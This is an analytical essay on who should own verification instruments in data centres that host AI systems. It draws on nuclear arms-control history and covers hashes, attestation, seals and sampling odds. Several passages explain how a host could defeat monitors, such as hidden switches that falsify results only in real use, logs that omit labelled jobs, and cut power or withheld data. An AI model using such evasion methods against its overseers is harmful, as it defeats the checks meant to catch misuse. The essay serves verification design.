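# Who should own the monitoring instruments when the inspected party hosts the AI system

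## What does owning a monitoring instrument consist of?

Verification means checking whether a party to an agreement does what it promised. In nuclear safeguards, arms control and lately artificial intelligence, inspectors do much of this checking with instruments such as cameras, seals, radiation detectors, power meters, devices on network cables and suites of test questions. These instruments usually have to work inside a building that belongs to the inspected party, which controls the doors, the electricity and the staff and so could tamper with them. If the inspectors bring their own device, the inspected party faces a different risk, that the device may collect more than anyone agreed to. Arms controllers have argued for decades over who should own the equipment. The same question now arises with AI, because the largest models run in data centres that belong to the companies and states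 whose conduct others want to check.

Suppose a state has agreed to test AI models for dangerous abilities before putting them into wide use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a rule, under which developers would test how far a model eases access to weapons of mass destruction and would have to deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale deployment. The state declares that a certain data centre serves only one model, and that this model has passed. A rival that wants proof could get it by reading the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the model, along with the records of customers' questions and the model's answers. The declaring state will not allow that, because anyone who obtains the weights can run the model, and the records hold customers' private data.

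Opening an account and questioning the model from outside would not help the rival much either. Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest operator might recognise the test questions and fake the result, and that public access reveals nothing about deployments the operator keeps from the public, such as a hacking campaign. Some instrument therefore has to be inside the data centre.

The declaring state is the *host*, the inspected party whose premises hold both the AI system and the instrument. Its rival is the *inspecting party*, which in other cases may be a regulator or a company. A *neutral body* is a third organisation that owns or runs instruments for both sides and answers to neither alone. Papers on computer security usually call the host the Prover and the inspecting party the Verifier.

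### The claims at stake

Proposals for checking AI deployments mostly concern three claims: which model a data centre serves, whether its chips do inference (running a finished model to answer users) or training (making or altering a model), and how much computing they do in total. Outsiders cannot check many other properties of a model, because even its developers cannot reliably verify its inner workings. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board says that outsiders could verify, today or soon, the amount of computing and how it is divided between training and inference.

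Each claim needs its own instrument. A power meter gives evidence about the amount of computing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies how to tell training from inference by measuring the electric current that feeds an NVIDIA H200 chip, including the difficult case of training hidden inside declared serving. To establish which model answered the customers, the inspecting party also needs a faithful record of inputs and outputs, and a way to rerun a sample of that work and check whether the declared model gives the recorded answers. No instrument in a known data centre will reveal a secret data centre elsewhere. Baker and colleagues treat finding secret sites as a separate task, for which inspectors would need other means, such as tracking chips from the factory onwards.

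### Three arrangements

The host can supply and run the instrument, leaving the inspecting party to examine what it can. Alternatively, the inspecting party can bring its own instrument, or a neutral body can own it and report to both.

The nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union did not rely on a neutral body. According to UNIDIR (2019), the UN's disarmament research institute, each side collected data on the other's forces and decided for itself whether the other complied, and the two discussed doubts in consultative bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual example of a neutral body, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, class most IAEA inspections as "inspector-driven", because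 the inspecting side designs and builds the equipment and the host can check it afterwards. They contrast this with some systems for measuring secret nuclear items, which the host designed and built and which the inspectors often had very limited opportunity to examine.

The IAEA can be both neutral and the inspecting party, because "neutral" describes only whom the owner answers to. The term doesn't cover who built the device, who has the key to the room or who reads the data, and these matter most to someone trying to cheat or spy.

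### The powers inside ownership

Ownership of an instrument is a bundle of at least seven powers, which different parties can hold:

- Designing and building the device. A builder can hide functions in it. Baker and colleagues warn that network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data passing along a cable, could conceal equipment for espionage or sabotage, and a host that builds its own instrument could as easily conceal a way to falsify the readings.
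- Holding legal title. This settles who may demand the device back or claim damages for it. Alone it is a weak power: an inspecting party may own a camera in law and have no means of reaching it once the host locks the door.
- Having physical custody between inspections. The host nearly always has it. MacArthur and colleagues call it "extremely difficult" for inspectors to keep control of equipment inside the host's facility, while the host's own worries about access shrink because the building is its own.
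- Maintaining and patching. A repair or a software update reopens a design that both sides had already approved, so the technician who installs it can undo months of checking.
- Holding the cryptographic keys. Whoever has the instrument's secret key can produce data that look as if they came from the instrument.
- Seeing the data first. An early reader can delay or filter the results, or learn secrets from them before anyone has removed the sensitive parts. IAEA equipment can encrypt its data so that only designated staff can read them and, where the state agrees, transmit them straight to the agency's offices.
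- Switching the device off or removing it. A host with custody can almost always cut the power. What matters then is whether the cut leaves a trace, and what the agreement says about it.

Technical proposals often reduce this list to one assumption. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026), the host controls the workload, the number formats, the chips' clock speeds and their idle states. The inspecting party has only a reading of total power from a meter outside the chip, and the analysis assumes that nobody can forge that reading. The assumption is reasonable for isolating a question in physics, but in a real building someone would have to make it true by building the meter, stopping the host's electricians from wiring around it, guarding its keys and carrying its readings out intact. Even then, as the same paper notes, a power reading cannot confirm that the declared computation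 took place.

### Authentication and certification

Both sides have to trust the instrument. *Authentication* is the inspecting party's process for gaining confidence that the instrument reports the truth. *Certification* is the host's process for gaining confidence that the instrument is safe and reveals nothing beyond what the two sides agreed.

These demands hardly conflict in their design principles. MacArthur and colleagues compared the principles that serve each purpose and found the lists nearly identical: simple, modular equipment with full documentation and no "black boxes", meaning parts that one side does not fully understand. The demands conflict when the instrument has to handle a secret. An information barrier lets a device measure something sensitive and display only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. This protects the host by hiding from the inspectors most of the evidence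 that would show the device works.

The two sides also disagree over who should handle the device last. If the inspectors open it alone just before use, the host cannot rule out that they added a transmitter. If the host then checks it again in private, the inspectors cannot rule out that the host altered the readings. The stakes also look uneven, since the host wants total confidence while the inspecting party accepts what the arms control literature calls "appropriate" confidence. MacArthur and colleagues think two things restore the balance. Most treaties are reciprocal, so the host will later inspect the other side, and either side can veto a design it dislikes. The veto should carry over to AI, but reciprocity may not, for instance where a regulator inspects a company and the company never inspects the regulator.

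The arrangement can fail in three ways. First, the instrument may give false readings. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) describes a "hidden switch" that makes equipment perform correctly during testing but give altered results in use. Performance tests will not find it, however thorough they are.

The instrument may leak secrets, sometimes unintentionally. Even a detector that shows only a green light can reveal information by finishing quickly because, as Tolk observes, a short counting time indicates a stronger radioactive source. The UN Scientific Advisory Board has a similar concern about AI, where seemingly dull facts such as a data centre's location or computing capacity could expose other strategic information.

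The host may also deny the inspecting party the use of the instrument by blocking access, cutting power or removing the device. Authentication guards against false reports and certification guards against leaks, but no examination of the hardware prevents denial, so the remedy has to come from the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself and presume that a host that refuses has something to hide.

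### Hashes, commitments, signatures and seals

Every arrangement uses a few of the same tools, including the *hash*, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

This makes a hash useful as a *commitment*. The host hands over the hash of today's records and keeps the records themselves. If the inspecting party later asks for a record, it can check that the host has not changed it since. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The inspecting party would hold only hashes. It would pick some at random, and the host would send the matching records to a secure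 facility that checks them without showing them to the inspecting party. Nuclear inspectors use a simpler version, which the IAEA calls a mailbox declaration. A plant operator regularly deposits operating data in a secure electronic mailbox, so the figures are already there when inspectors arrive at short notice. A commitment prevents the host from changing a record undetected, but it doesn't show whether the record was accurate to begin with.

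A *digital signature* is a code computed from a message with a secret key, which others can check with a matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US government's specification, signatures are used to detect unauthorised changes and confirm who signed, and the recipient can use them as evidence before a third party. An instrument can sign its readings, and some chips can sign a statement about the hardware and software they run, a process called attestation. A valid signature shows only which key signed the message and that the message hasn't changed since. A thermometer that signs its readings correctly will still mislead if someone has put it in a bucket of ice. If someone steals the key, the signed readings can no longer be trusted, and the IAEA does not allow data from equipment with a compromised security-critical component to support its conclusions.

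A *seal* does for a box or a door roughly what a hash does for a file. It joins the moving parts of a container so that nobody can get in without opening the seal or breaking the container. It reveals entry afterwards but does not prevent it. Inspectors who rely on a seal have to examine the container and the fastening as well as the seal itself.

### Credible assurance

No arrangement offers certainty. The IAEA states that absolute assurance is impossible and seeks to provide "credible assurances" instead. For an AI deployment, an arrangement gives *credible assurance* if it is likely to detect a significant violation in time to act on it, and if the inspecting party can defend the finding to a sceptic.

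"Large enough to matter" needs a number. In its preface to a 1985 book by Allan Krass, the peace research institute SIPRI wrote that since total certainty is unobtainable, governments must ask what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. For nuclear material, the IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the approximate amount at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. AI has no agreed figure. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, and acknowledge that smaller deployments of a powerful model might also be dangerous.

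Whoever chooses the threshold decides how much checking is enough. If a host falsifies a fraction *p* of its records and the inspecting party examines *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks catch a host that misreports 0.1% of its records with about 96% probability, however many records there are. But if a host with a billion records needs to falsify only a thousand, the same 3,200 checks have about a 0.3% chance of catching it. The overall odds of detection are also no better than those in the weakest part of the system, because, as Baker and colleagues argue, a rational cheat will cheat wherever detection is least likely.

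The frequency of inspections also matters. The IAEA decides how often to inspect partly by estimating how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into finished weapon components, which is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. A monthly check might catch a training run that lasts half a year, but it would do little against a host that can put an untested model into service overnight.

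Sceptics are the hardest to satisfy. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, distinguishes monitoring, which gathers information, from verification, which is a political judgement about compliance. He recalls how long it took to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles, even though Scuds are large and the inspectors had unlimited access. Good data did not settle the question while people doubted it. Sceptics can easily dismiss an instrument's readings if only one side has controlled it. The rival can claim that the host wrote the readings itself if the host held the keys, and the host can dismiss an accusation as fabricated if only the rival's engineers have ever opened the device.

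## What happens when the inspected party supplies the instrument?

When the host supplies the instrument, inspectors have to rely on a machine built by the party they are inspecting. Arms controllers call this arrangement *host supply* and came to favour it in the 1990s, when the United States and Russia began to plan inspections of plutonium from dismantled warheads. In *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, Kouzes and Fuller (2001) call it the most likely arrangement whenever inspectors have to measure something sensitive. Inspectors at civilian nuclear plants and the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban also use host-owned equipment, though under quite different conditions.

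### Why the host builds the detector

At a civilian plant, IAEA inspectors can measure every nuclear property of the plutonium and take samples. No nuclear-armed state would allow this with plutonium from a warhead. The plutonium's gamma rays reveal its isotopic composition (the proportions of the different kinds of plutonium atom), which Russia classifies. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty adds a legal obstacle, because it forbids nuclear-armed states to help others acquire the bomb, and design details that reached an international inspectorate could give such help.

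The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. Its experts first looked for a measuring method that could not pick up anything secret, and found none. Any useful detector would therefore hold secret data during the measurement, and a foreign detector might store or transmit that data.

According to Mayhew's *Verification Is Possible* (2021), if the IAEA had brought its own equipment, the United States or Russia would have examined it using undisclosed methods. If they rejected it, they might have refused to explain why, or even to return it. If they accepted it, the IAEA would have had to satisfy itself that the examiners had not altered anything. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, report that the examination alone might have taken 18 months.

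Equipment built by the host country avoids most of this. Shea (2001), who headed the IAEA's office for the project, wrote in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that each country would have to manufacture the instruments used on its own soil. The United States and Russia planned the same for a store at Mayak, which the Americans were building to hold up to 50 tons of plutonium from Russian weapons. Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001) wrote in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* that Russia was to build the measuring equipment so that American inspectors would learn nothing classified from it. One device would check every canister on arrival for weapons-grade plutonium. Another would take fuller measurements of a sample of the stored canisters, including the mass of plutonium inside.

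### A measurement behind an information barrier

The Trilateral Initiative's main instrument was a detector system called AVNG. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes its design. AVNG combined two kinds of detector that IAEA inspectors already used and trusted, and enclosed them in an information barrier that would show the inspectors only a pass or a fail.

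The system measured *attributes*, which are agreed physical properties. The alternative is a *template*, a comparison between the item and a known example of the same thing. Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001), in *Authentication Procedures*, point out that a template system can find two items similar without any analysis of the physics. It does, however, require a known example that both sides accept as genuine, and a real warhead is the hardest thing to authenticate. The Initiative chose three attributes:

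- The container holds plutonium.
- The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as it is in weapons-grade material.
- The mass of plutonium exceeds a threshold that the parties would set for each site.

On start-up, the system runs a gamma-ray calibration, measures the background with the chamber empty, and checks the neutron counter with a californium source. The operator then loads the sealed container into the shielded chamber and closes the door. A few simple switches select the type of measurement, and there is no keyboard.

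A germanium detector records the energies of the gamma rays, which show whether plutonium is present and in what isotopic ratio. At the same time, a neutron counter registers the bursts of neutrons that plutonium-240 releases when its atoms split spontaneously. Calculating the total mass requires both readings. If the neutrons correspond to 66 grams of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays show this isotope makes up 6.6% of the plutonium, the container holds about 1 kilogram. The computer compares each result with its threshold and sends a yes or no through a one-way connection to the lights outside.

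The rest of the design is meant to prevent permanent storage of the detectors' measurements. The computers have no hard drives. Their programs are on chips that nobody can rewrite, and the measurements are in memory that empties when the power goes off. A separate circuit, called the security watchdog, cuts the power if anyone opens a cabinet during a secret measurement.

An inspector who saw only coloured lights would have little reason to believe them, so the system has two modes. In *open mode*, used for unclassified plutonium, inspectors can see the raw data and the calculated results on a monitor or printout. In *secure mode*, used for classified items, they see only a yes or no, and nobody can attach a display. Inspectors see that the system gives correct answers in open mode and infer that it also does so in secure mode.

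That inference holds only if the machine behaves the same way in both modes. Langner and colleagues tried to ensure this by separating the security circuits from the measuring equipment. Only power passes between them, so the measuring equipment receives no indication of whether an item is classified.

American laboratories built two prototypes and demonstrated them in 1999 and 2000. Both developed intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode. The engineers lost a great deal of time on these faults because secure mode gave no diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues suggested a private display that would show error codes only to the host. This would help with repairs, but the inspectors would have to take the host's word for why a measurement had failed.

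Choosing test objects was also a problem. Inspectors normally check a detector with material they have measured independently. The best test object for a warhead detector would be a piece of a warhead, but inspectors are not allowed to measure one, so they have to use unclassified plutonium that may be quite unlike the stored items.

### The hidden switch

A dishonest host would want a machine that gives false results only in secure mode, and a hidden switch of the kind Tolk describes would provide one. Geelhood and colleagues explain that such a switch might be software or circuitry that waits for a trigger, such as a transmitted signal or a particular set of circumstances, and then changes the result. They consider the memory chips that hold the program especially vulnerable, because the host could swap in a version that passes bad items when triggered.

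Functional testing, in which inspectors present known sources and check whether the right lights come on, will not expose a hidden switch. According to Kouzes and Fuller, such tests can reveal only a design error, a manufacturing fault or a broken part. Geelhood and colleagues add that the tests would reveal the switch only if someone compelled the host to supply the trigger.

The probability calculation for random record checks does not apply either. Those checks can catch cheating because the false records already exist when inspectors take their sample, whereas a hidden switch produces no false results during testing. Inspectors are also unlikely to guess the trigger. If it were a 32-bit code, a million random attempts would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of hitting it.

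A data centre's own activity log could have the same flaw. The host could write software that correctly records every job the inspecting party submits as a test but omits any job that carries a certain label.

The inspecting party therefore has to examine how the instrument works inside, as well as what it does. Kouzes and Fuller want inspectors to receive the complete source code, rebuild the program with the same tools the host used, and confirm that the result matches what is on the machine. They also want photographs of the circuit boards to compare with the drawings, and a duplicate system that inspectors can take apart in their own laboratory. They consider random selection of parts perhaps the most powerful method. The information barrier's shielding also helps, because it makes it harder to send a trigger signal in as well as to get secrets out.

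All of this favours primitive equipment. Kouzes and Fuller prefer an old, simple processor to a fast one with unneeded features, because inspectors have to account for every feature. AI servers are at the other extreme, with tens of billions of transistors on each processor and control software that manufacturers often keep secret.

Inspectors also have to start authentication early and repeat it after any repair or upgrade. Kouzes and Fuller propose five levels of authentication. At the lowest, the builder provides no design documents and lets nobody witness a comprehensive test, so inspectors can have no confidence in the equipment. Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues expect cost and time to rise steeply as the required confidence increases, and they don't expect authentication ever to provide certainty.

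Geelhood and colleagues argue that if inspectors cannot establish that a measuring system is credible, it would be much cheaper to believe the host's statement about the canister. The inspectors would be relying on the host's word either way, and the measuring system would only add expense.

### The Trilateral Initiative

The Initiative came closer than any other project to giving an international inspectorate such a system. The parties limited its aim to verifying classified plutonium, without trying to establish that it had come from a warhead, because proof of origin would have exposed more secrets. As a working figure, they treated a loss of about 1% of the monitored stock as a possible sign of strategic change, so inspectors would take samples large enough to detect a loss of that size.

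The working group considered two options for authentication. The IAEA could produce the equipment and let the states review it, which would mean a long delay. Alternatively, the states could produce several identical copies, and the IAEA would take some away to examine and keep the rest under seal. Cliff and colleagues report that the group thought the second option more workable. Mayhew adds that all three parties were to take part in design, manufacture, testing and authentication. The host would still have supplied the equipment, in the sense that it owned the factory and had first access, but foreign engineers would have been involved from the start of the design.

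Nobody tried this with a system in service. The project ended in September 2002, and the AVNG took until 2009 to complete. According to *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019), the three parties shared the initial design, the United States paid for the final system, and a Russian weapons laboratory in the closed city of Sarov built it.

*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes the AVNG system's three-day trial in June 2009. The machine and the plutonium were in a secure area. The American observers sat in a conference room elsewhere, followed events by telephone each morning and watched a video of them in the afternoon. To check that the video was not an old recording, they handed over an unpredictable object each day, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it on the screen. They also asked the operators by telephone to wave at the camera, and once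 chose which plutonium source the machine would measure next.

The Russian laboratory had made four plutonium sources of between 1 and 3.5 kilograms, with different isotopic ratios, and a decoy that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. Every measurement in the trial produced the right pattern of lights. The operators then opened a door during a secure measurement, interrupted one run with the emergency button and switched off the power during another. The system shut down as intended.

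The trial showed that an information barrier can work with kilogram quantities of real plutonium, but it was a functional test and could not have exposed a hidden switch. Such a switch might have used the container's shape as its trigger. Grooves in the sides of a container signalled that the contents were unclassified and that the system could use open mode. To imitate a classified item, the operators filled in the groove. The machine could therefore distinguish a test object from a real one by its shape, which is the information a cheat would need. Strict separation between the security circuits and the measuring equipment, as Langner and colleagues had specified, would keep that information out of the calculation, but inspectors would have to confirm that the finished machine maintained this separation. Smith and MacArthur note that the AVNG relied more on software to control access to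 information than earlier American systems had. Nothing suggests that the Russian builders cheated, but the IAEA would have had to carry out its own authentication before using the machine.

Political change did more than technical trouble to end the Initiative. Shea recalled in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the two states were very close to a model agreement in November 2001, but the new administrations of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had less interest in it than their predecessors. A separate American-Russian agreement on plutonium disposal had also drawn attention away from the Initiative. Cliff and colleagues describe a practical mismatch as well, in that the Americans wanted to submit whole plutonium cores while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an agreement and did not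 get it.

The working group's final report found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the inspections. That was generous, because the parties had still not settled how the IAEA would authenticate the equipment, which Shea had described in 2001 as its hardest task. Mayhew thinks they could have resolved it with more time. Since no inspector ever had to base a conclusion on the equipment, we cannot tell from the Initiative whether a sceptical government would have accepted evidence from instruments the host supplied. The underlying problem is still under discussion. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), a report on a workshop for diplomats and officials, lists among its themes how to verify warheads without endangering classified information.

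### Joint use at civilian plants

The IAEA has more practical experience with equipment that it shares with a plant operator or a state authority, which it calls *joint use*. It has a legal reason to share, because its standard safeguards agreement requires it to make full use of the state's own system of nuclear accounting and to avoid unnecessary duplication. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, call sharing the only viable way for the IAEA to meet its goals at large automated plants, where monitoring equipment is expensive and is installed deep inside the process.

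The advantages of sharing the operator's instruments are mostly practical. An operator's sensor may be in a place where the IAEA could never install its own. Sharing also spreads the cost, spares the operator a second set of devices and reduces the radiation dose that inspectors and technicians receive. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) adds that the IAEA's workload is growing faster than its budget.

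One objection to sharing instruments is that an operator that knows exactly how an instrument performs, and can see its data, can defeat it more easily. The IAEA may also struggle to show that the data are genuine, and outsiders may doubt that its conclusions are independent. Protecting against these risks can cost more than sharing saves.

The IAEA therefore attaches conditions. Its head of safeguards must approve each arrangement, and specialists must look for weaknesses in the system as the parties will use it, in addition to the review that every IAEA instrument undergoes. The equipment goes under IAEA seals, or common seals that belong to both parties, and the operator may open it only when an inspector is present. Only the IAEA may install upgrades and software patches, whoever proposed them. Legal title may well stay with the operator, but the IAEA takes over most of the powers that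 the operator could use to cheat.

The least intuitive rule is the one about data, which requires the operator to declare how much material it has before it sees the shared instrument's reading. Every measurement contains some error, and an operator that knew the error could exploit it. Suppose a tank holds 100 kilograms of plutonium and the instrument reads 99. If the operator sees the reading first, it can declare 99 kilograms and remove one, and its declaration will match the reading. Tolk and Zendel note that some data may never reach the operator. They treat anything that leaves a sealed enclosure unencrypted as already shared.

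This matters in practice because some plants are very large. Finch and colleagues cite the IAEA's experience at Rokkasho, a plant in northern Japan for extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel. It is designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year, which would yield roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium. A 1% error in measuring that output would be 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA regards as enough for a possible bomb. The material also moves as a liquid through tanks and pipes behind heavy shielding, where a complete second set of sensors would be very hard to fit. Inspectors at such a plant can hardly avoid sharing equipment with the operator, and a careless sharing rule could hide the loss of a large amount of plutonium.

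Operators dislike the conditions. Tolk and Zendel report that partners often ask the IAEA, "Why don't you trust us?" They answer that the trust being asked for would often let partners alter the equipment or the data. Unless the IAEA's director general orders otherwise, the agency has to treat a partner as a potential adversary with the resources of a state. Such an adversary knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys, and it can obtain a copy of the instrument to practise on, make exact counterfeits of its housing and exploit unpublished software flaws.

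Some of the complaints are more mundane. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) describes a plant where the builders had laid long sensor cables without tamper-indicating conduit. The plant later had to fit several hundred metres of it, with sealed junction boxes. Inspectors must periodically examine such surfaces, sometimes from scaffolding, with plant staff as escorts. If an instrument fails, the operator may have to wait for the IAEA before anyone can repair it. Tolk, Merkle and Aparo advise against joint-use arrangements for operators that need their data at once. They also say operators tend to overlook that reliable data can clear an honest plant of suspicion when an error or an unknown intruder has corrupted the figures.

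One way to ease these conflicts is to leave the operator's instrument alone and copy its output. Finch and colleagues describe a device that sits on the signal line, as close to the sensor as possible, and sends the inspectors an exact, cryptographically protected copy of every byte. The operator keeps its own data stream and works as before. Engineers field-tested the device at Springfields, a nuclear fuel factory in north-west England. The account of the test describes the method but gives no performance figures.

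A branched copy proves that the inspectors received the signal that passed through the cable at the branch. It does not protect against interference further upstream, where the operator might have miscalibrated the sensor or moved the object it measures. Finch and colleagues propose using such copies where the data are not sensitive, such as the weights that cranes record as they lift spent fuel into disposal canisters. In a data centre, the closest equivalents are the power and cooling readings that the operator already collects. The inspecting party could copy these with little risk of exposing secrets, but would still need to know that no cable bypassed the meter.

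### Test-ban stations that belong to their hosts

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996 but not yet in force, gives the host even more control. Under Article IV, the states that host the monitoring stations own and operate them. The planned network has 321 stations and 16 laboratories worldwide. Some stations record vibrations in the ground or the sea, others record very low-frequency sound, and the rest sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which makes the data available to every member state.

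The host owns the stations, but the treaty organisation in Vienna sets the technical standards, certifies each station and pays most of the running costs. Digital signatures let the centre check that nobody has altered the data in transit. A seismometer that records distant earthquakes reveals no military secrets, so the host needs no information barrier, and inspectors can study the raw data for as long as they like.

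The strongest safeguard in the nuclear test ban treaty's monitoring network is that stations in many countries record the same underground explosion, because its shock travels through the whole Earth. A host that falsified its readings would have to explain why they differed from those of its neighbours, and from those of universities and foreign governments outside the network. North Korea has not signed the treaty and hosts no station, yet the network detected all six of its nuclear tests.

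People outside a data centre can observe its power lines and cooling plant, but no instrument in a neighbouring country can detect which model it is serving. An inspecting party that wanted overlapping evidence would have to get it from several instruments inside the building, where the host could interfere with all of them.

Even the test-ban treaty organisation cannot make a host keep its monitoring stations running. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed several nuclear specialists and released radiation. Four stations in the organisation's network, three seismic and one acoustic, detected it. Within days, four of Russia's radionuclide stations, the kind that could have shown what had burned or exploded, stopped sending data to Vienna. The organisation asked about the missing data, and Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov,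 replied that sending it was voluntary.

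## What happens when the inspecting party brings its own instrument?

An inspecting party that builds its own instrument doesn't have to search it for a hidden switch. Its engineers chose the parts and wrote the program, and they can keep identical units at home for comparison. The host has to do the checking instead, because it is letting a foreign device into a building that holds secrets.

### The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk

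The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned a class of land-based missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. A factory at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 and went on assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The missiles left the factory in closed canisters on railcars, and American inspectors at the gate could not tell from the outside which missile a canister held.

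The Americans therefore built CargoScan beside the railway line. Lifflander (2015) describes it as an oversized X-ray machine. It could image the inside of a railcar at a resolution of about 7 millimetres, and an unrestricted scan would have shown an SS-25 from end to end.

The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the two governments agreed on in December 1989, set limits on the scan. The Americans could image only a 3.4-metre stretch around the missile's second stage, excluding a band 1.39 metres high through the middle. The strips above and below this band showed where the stage's casing began and ended, so the inspectors could check its dimensions without seeing what was inside.

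The Soviets had several ways to confirm that the scan stayed within these limits. They could shield the rest of the missile, and they fixed markers to the railcar to show where the beam had to go on and off. They also placed small radiation detectors along the side of the railcar, and both parties read them after each scan to see where the X-rays had fallen. They could use their own equipment to measure the beam's power and record when it was running. If an image extended beyond the agreed zone, the Americans had to erase it while the Soviets watched, and then scan again.

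The Americans brought a backup generator, so a power cut would not have stopped them for long. A scanner breakdown was a bigger risk. If the inspectors could not repair the scanner within four hours, the railcar could leave unscanned, unless the Soviets or an event beyond anyone's control had caused the fault.

Even with a signed agreement and a working machine, the Soviets could still prevent a scan. According to a history of the inspections published by the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials raised objections in late February 1990 about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of data on magnetic tape. When a railcar carrying a missile left the factory on 1 March, the Soviets refused to move it into the scanner. The railcar stayed in a building in the American compound, where Americans watched it constantly, until the Soviets took it away on the evening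 of 9 March. Two more railcars left that day without a scan.

The American commander photographed the first railcar and asked the Soviets to open the canister, as the treaty allowed, and they did. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the scanner could do. The scanner was operating by the end of the month.

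Because the Americans owned the scanner, their own staff saw the refusal as it happened and could document it, but they had no power over the railcar. The treaty gave them another way to look inside, so they lost less evidence than the diplomatic row might suggest. An unattended instrument in a data centre would leave the inspecting party in a weaker position, because nobody would be there to ask for the equivalent of an open canister.

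### Radiation detectors that the host could take apart

Inspectors at former SS-20 bases used a portable neutron detector to tell the SS-20 from the SS-25. The SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had one, so the two missiles gave off different patterns of neutrons. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991) describes a 12-month effort, led by the American weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, to finish the device after the treaty was signed. The Soviet Union had to approve the detector, and so did American export-control authorities, because handing an instrument to a rival can expose the secrets of the country that made it.

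Under the Memorandum of Agreement, the Americans had to bring three detectors. The Soviets chose one to buy and had 30 days to decide whether to permit the type. They could partly dismantle the other two, as long as the Americans were present and the examination did no damage. The Americans could then retest them to make sure they still worked. Between inspections, the detectors stayed in the Soviet Union in containers with American seals, in storage that neither side could open alone. Each arriving team had up to four hours to check the seals and the devices.

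This sequence largely settles who handles the device last. The host examines it, the inspecting party tests it afterwards, and from then on neither side can reach it without the other. The host also has its own unit to study at leisure. However, the purchased unit could still differ from the ones in the store in a way that a partial dismantling would miss.

The measurement was coarse. A missile passed if every reading was within 50% of the reading that the two sides had earlier taken at the same point on a known SS-25. Otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister. They also had to open one canister of the inspectors' choice at each inspection, whatever the detector showed.

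START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, kept much of this procedure. The US State Department's *Annex 15 Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* required the inspecting party to deliver one of each item, except the calibration source, for the host to buy or examine before the item's first use in an inspection. The treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission also provided that the host's escort would take the radiation measurements. So the inspecting party designed and owned the detector, while the host's staff operated it under observation. The inspectors' satellite receivers, by contrast, belonged to the host, which supplied them according to the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol*.

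Under New START, the 2010 successor treaty, inspectors used neutron detectors to confirm that objects were non-nuclear. According to *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018), American inspectors had recently taken a new Sandia model to Russia for the first time. The host has little to fear from such a measurement, because a truly non-nuclear object has no warhead design to reveal.

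### UN inspectors in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM was a UN body, but it borrowed specialists and equipment from member governments, especially the United States. Iraq had just lost the war and had little say in what they brought. The commission's instruments included cameras at Iraqi sites that sent pictures by radio to its office in Baghdad.

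In January 1999 American newspapers reported that United States intelligence had used the inspections as cover for spying. In March *The Washington Post* reported that American technicians had hidden equipment in the camera network, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to intercept Iraqi military communications.

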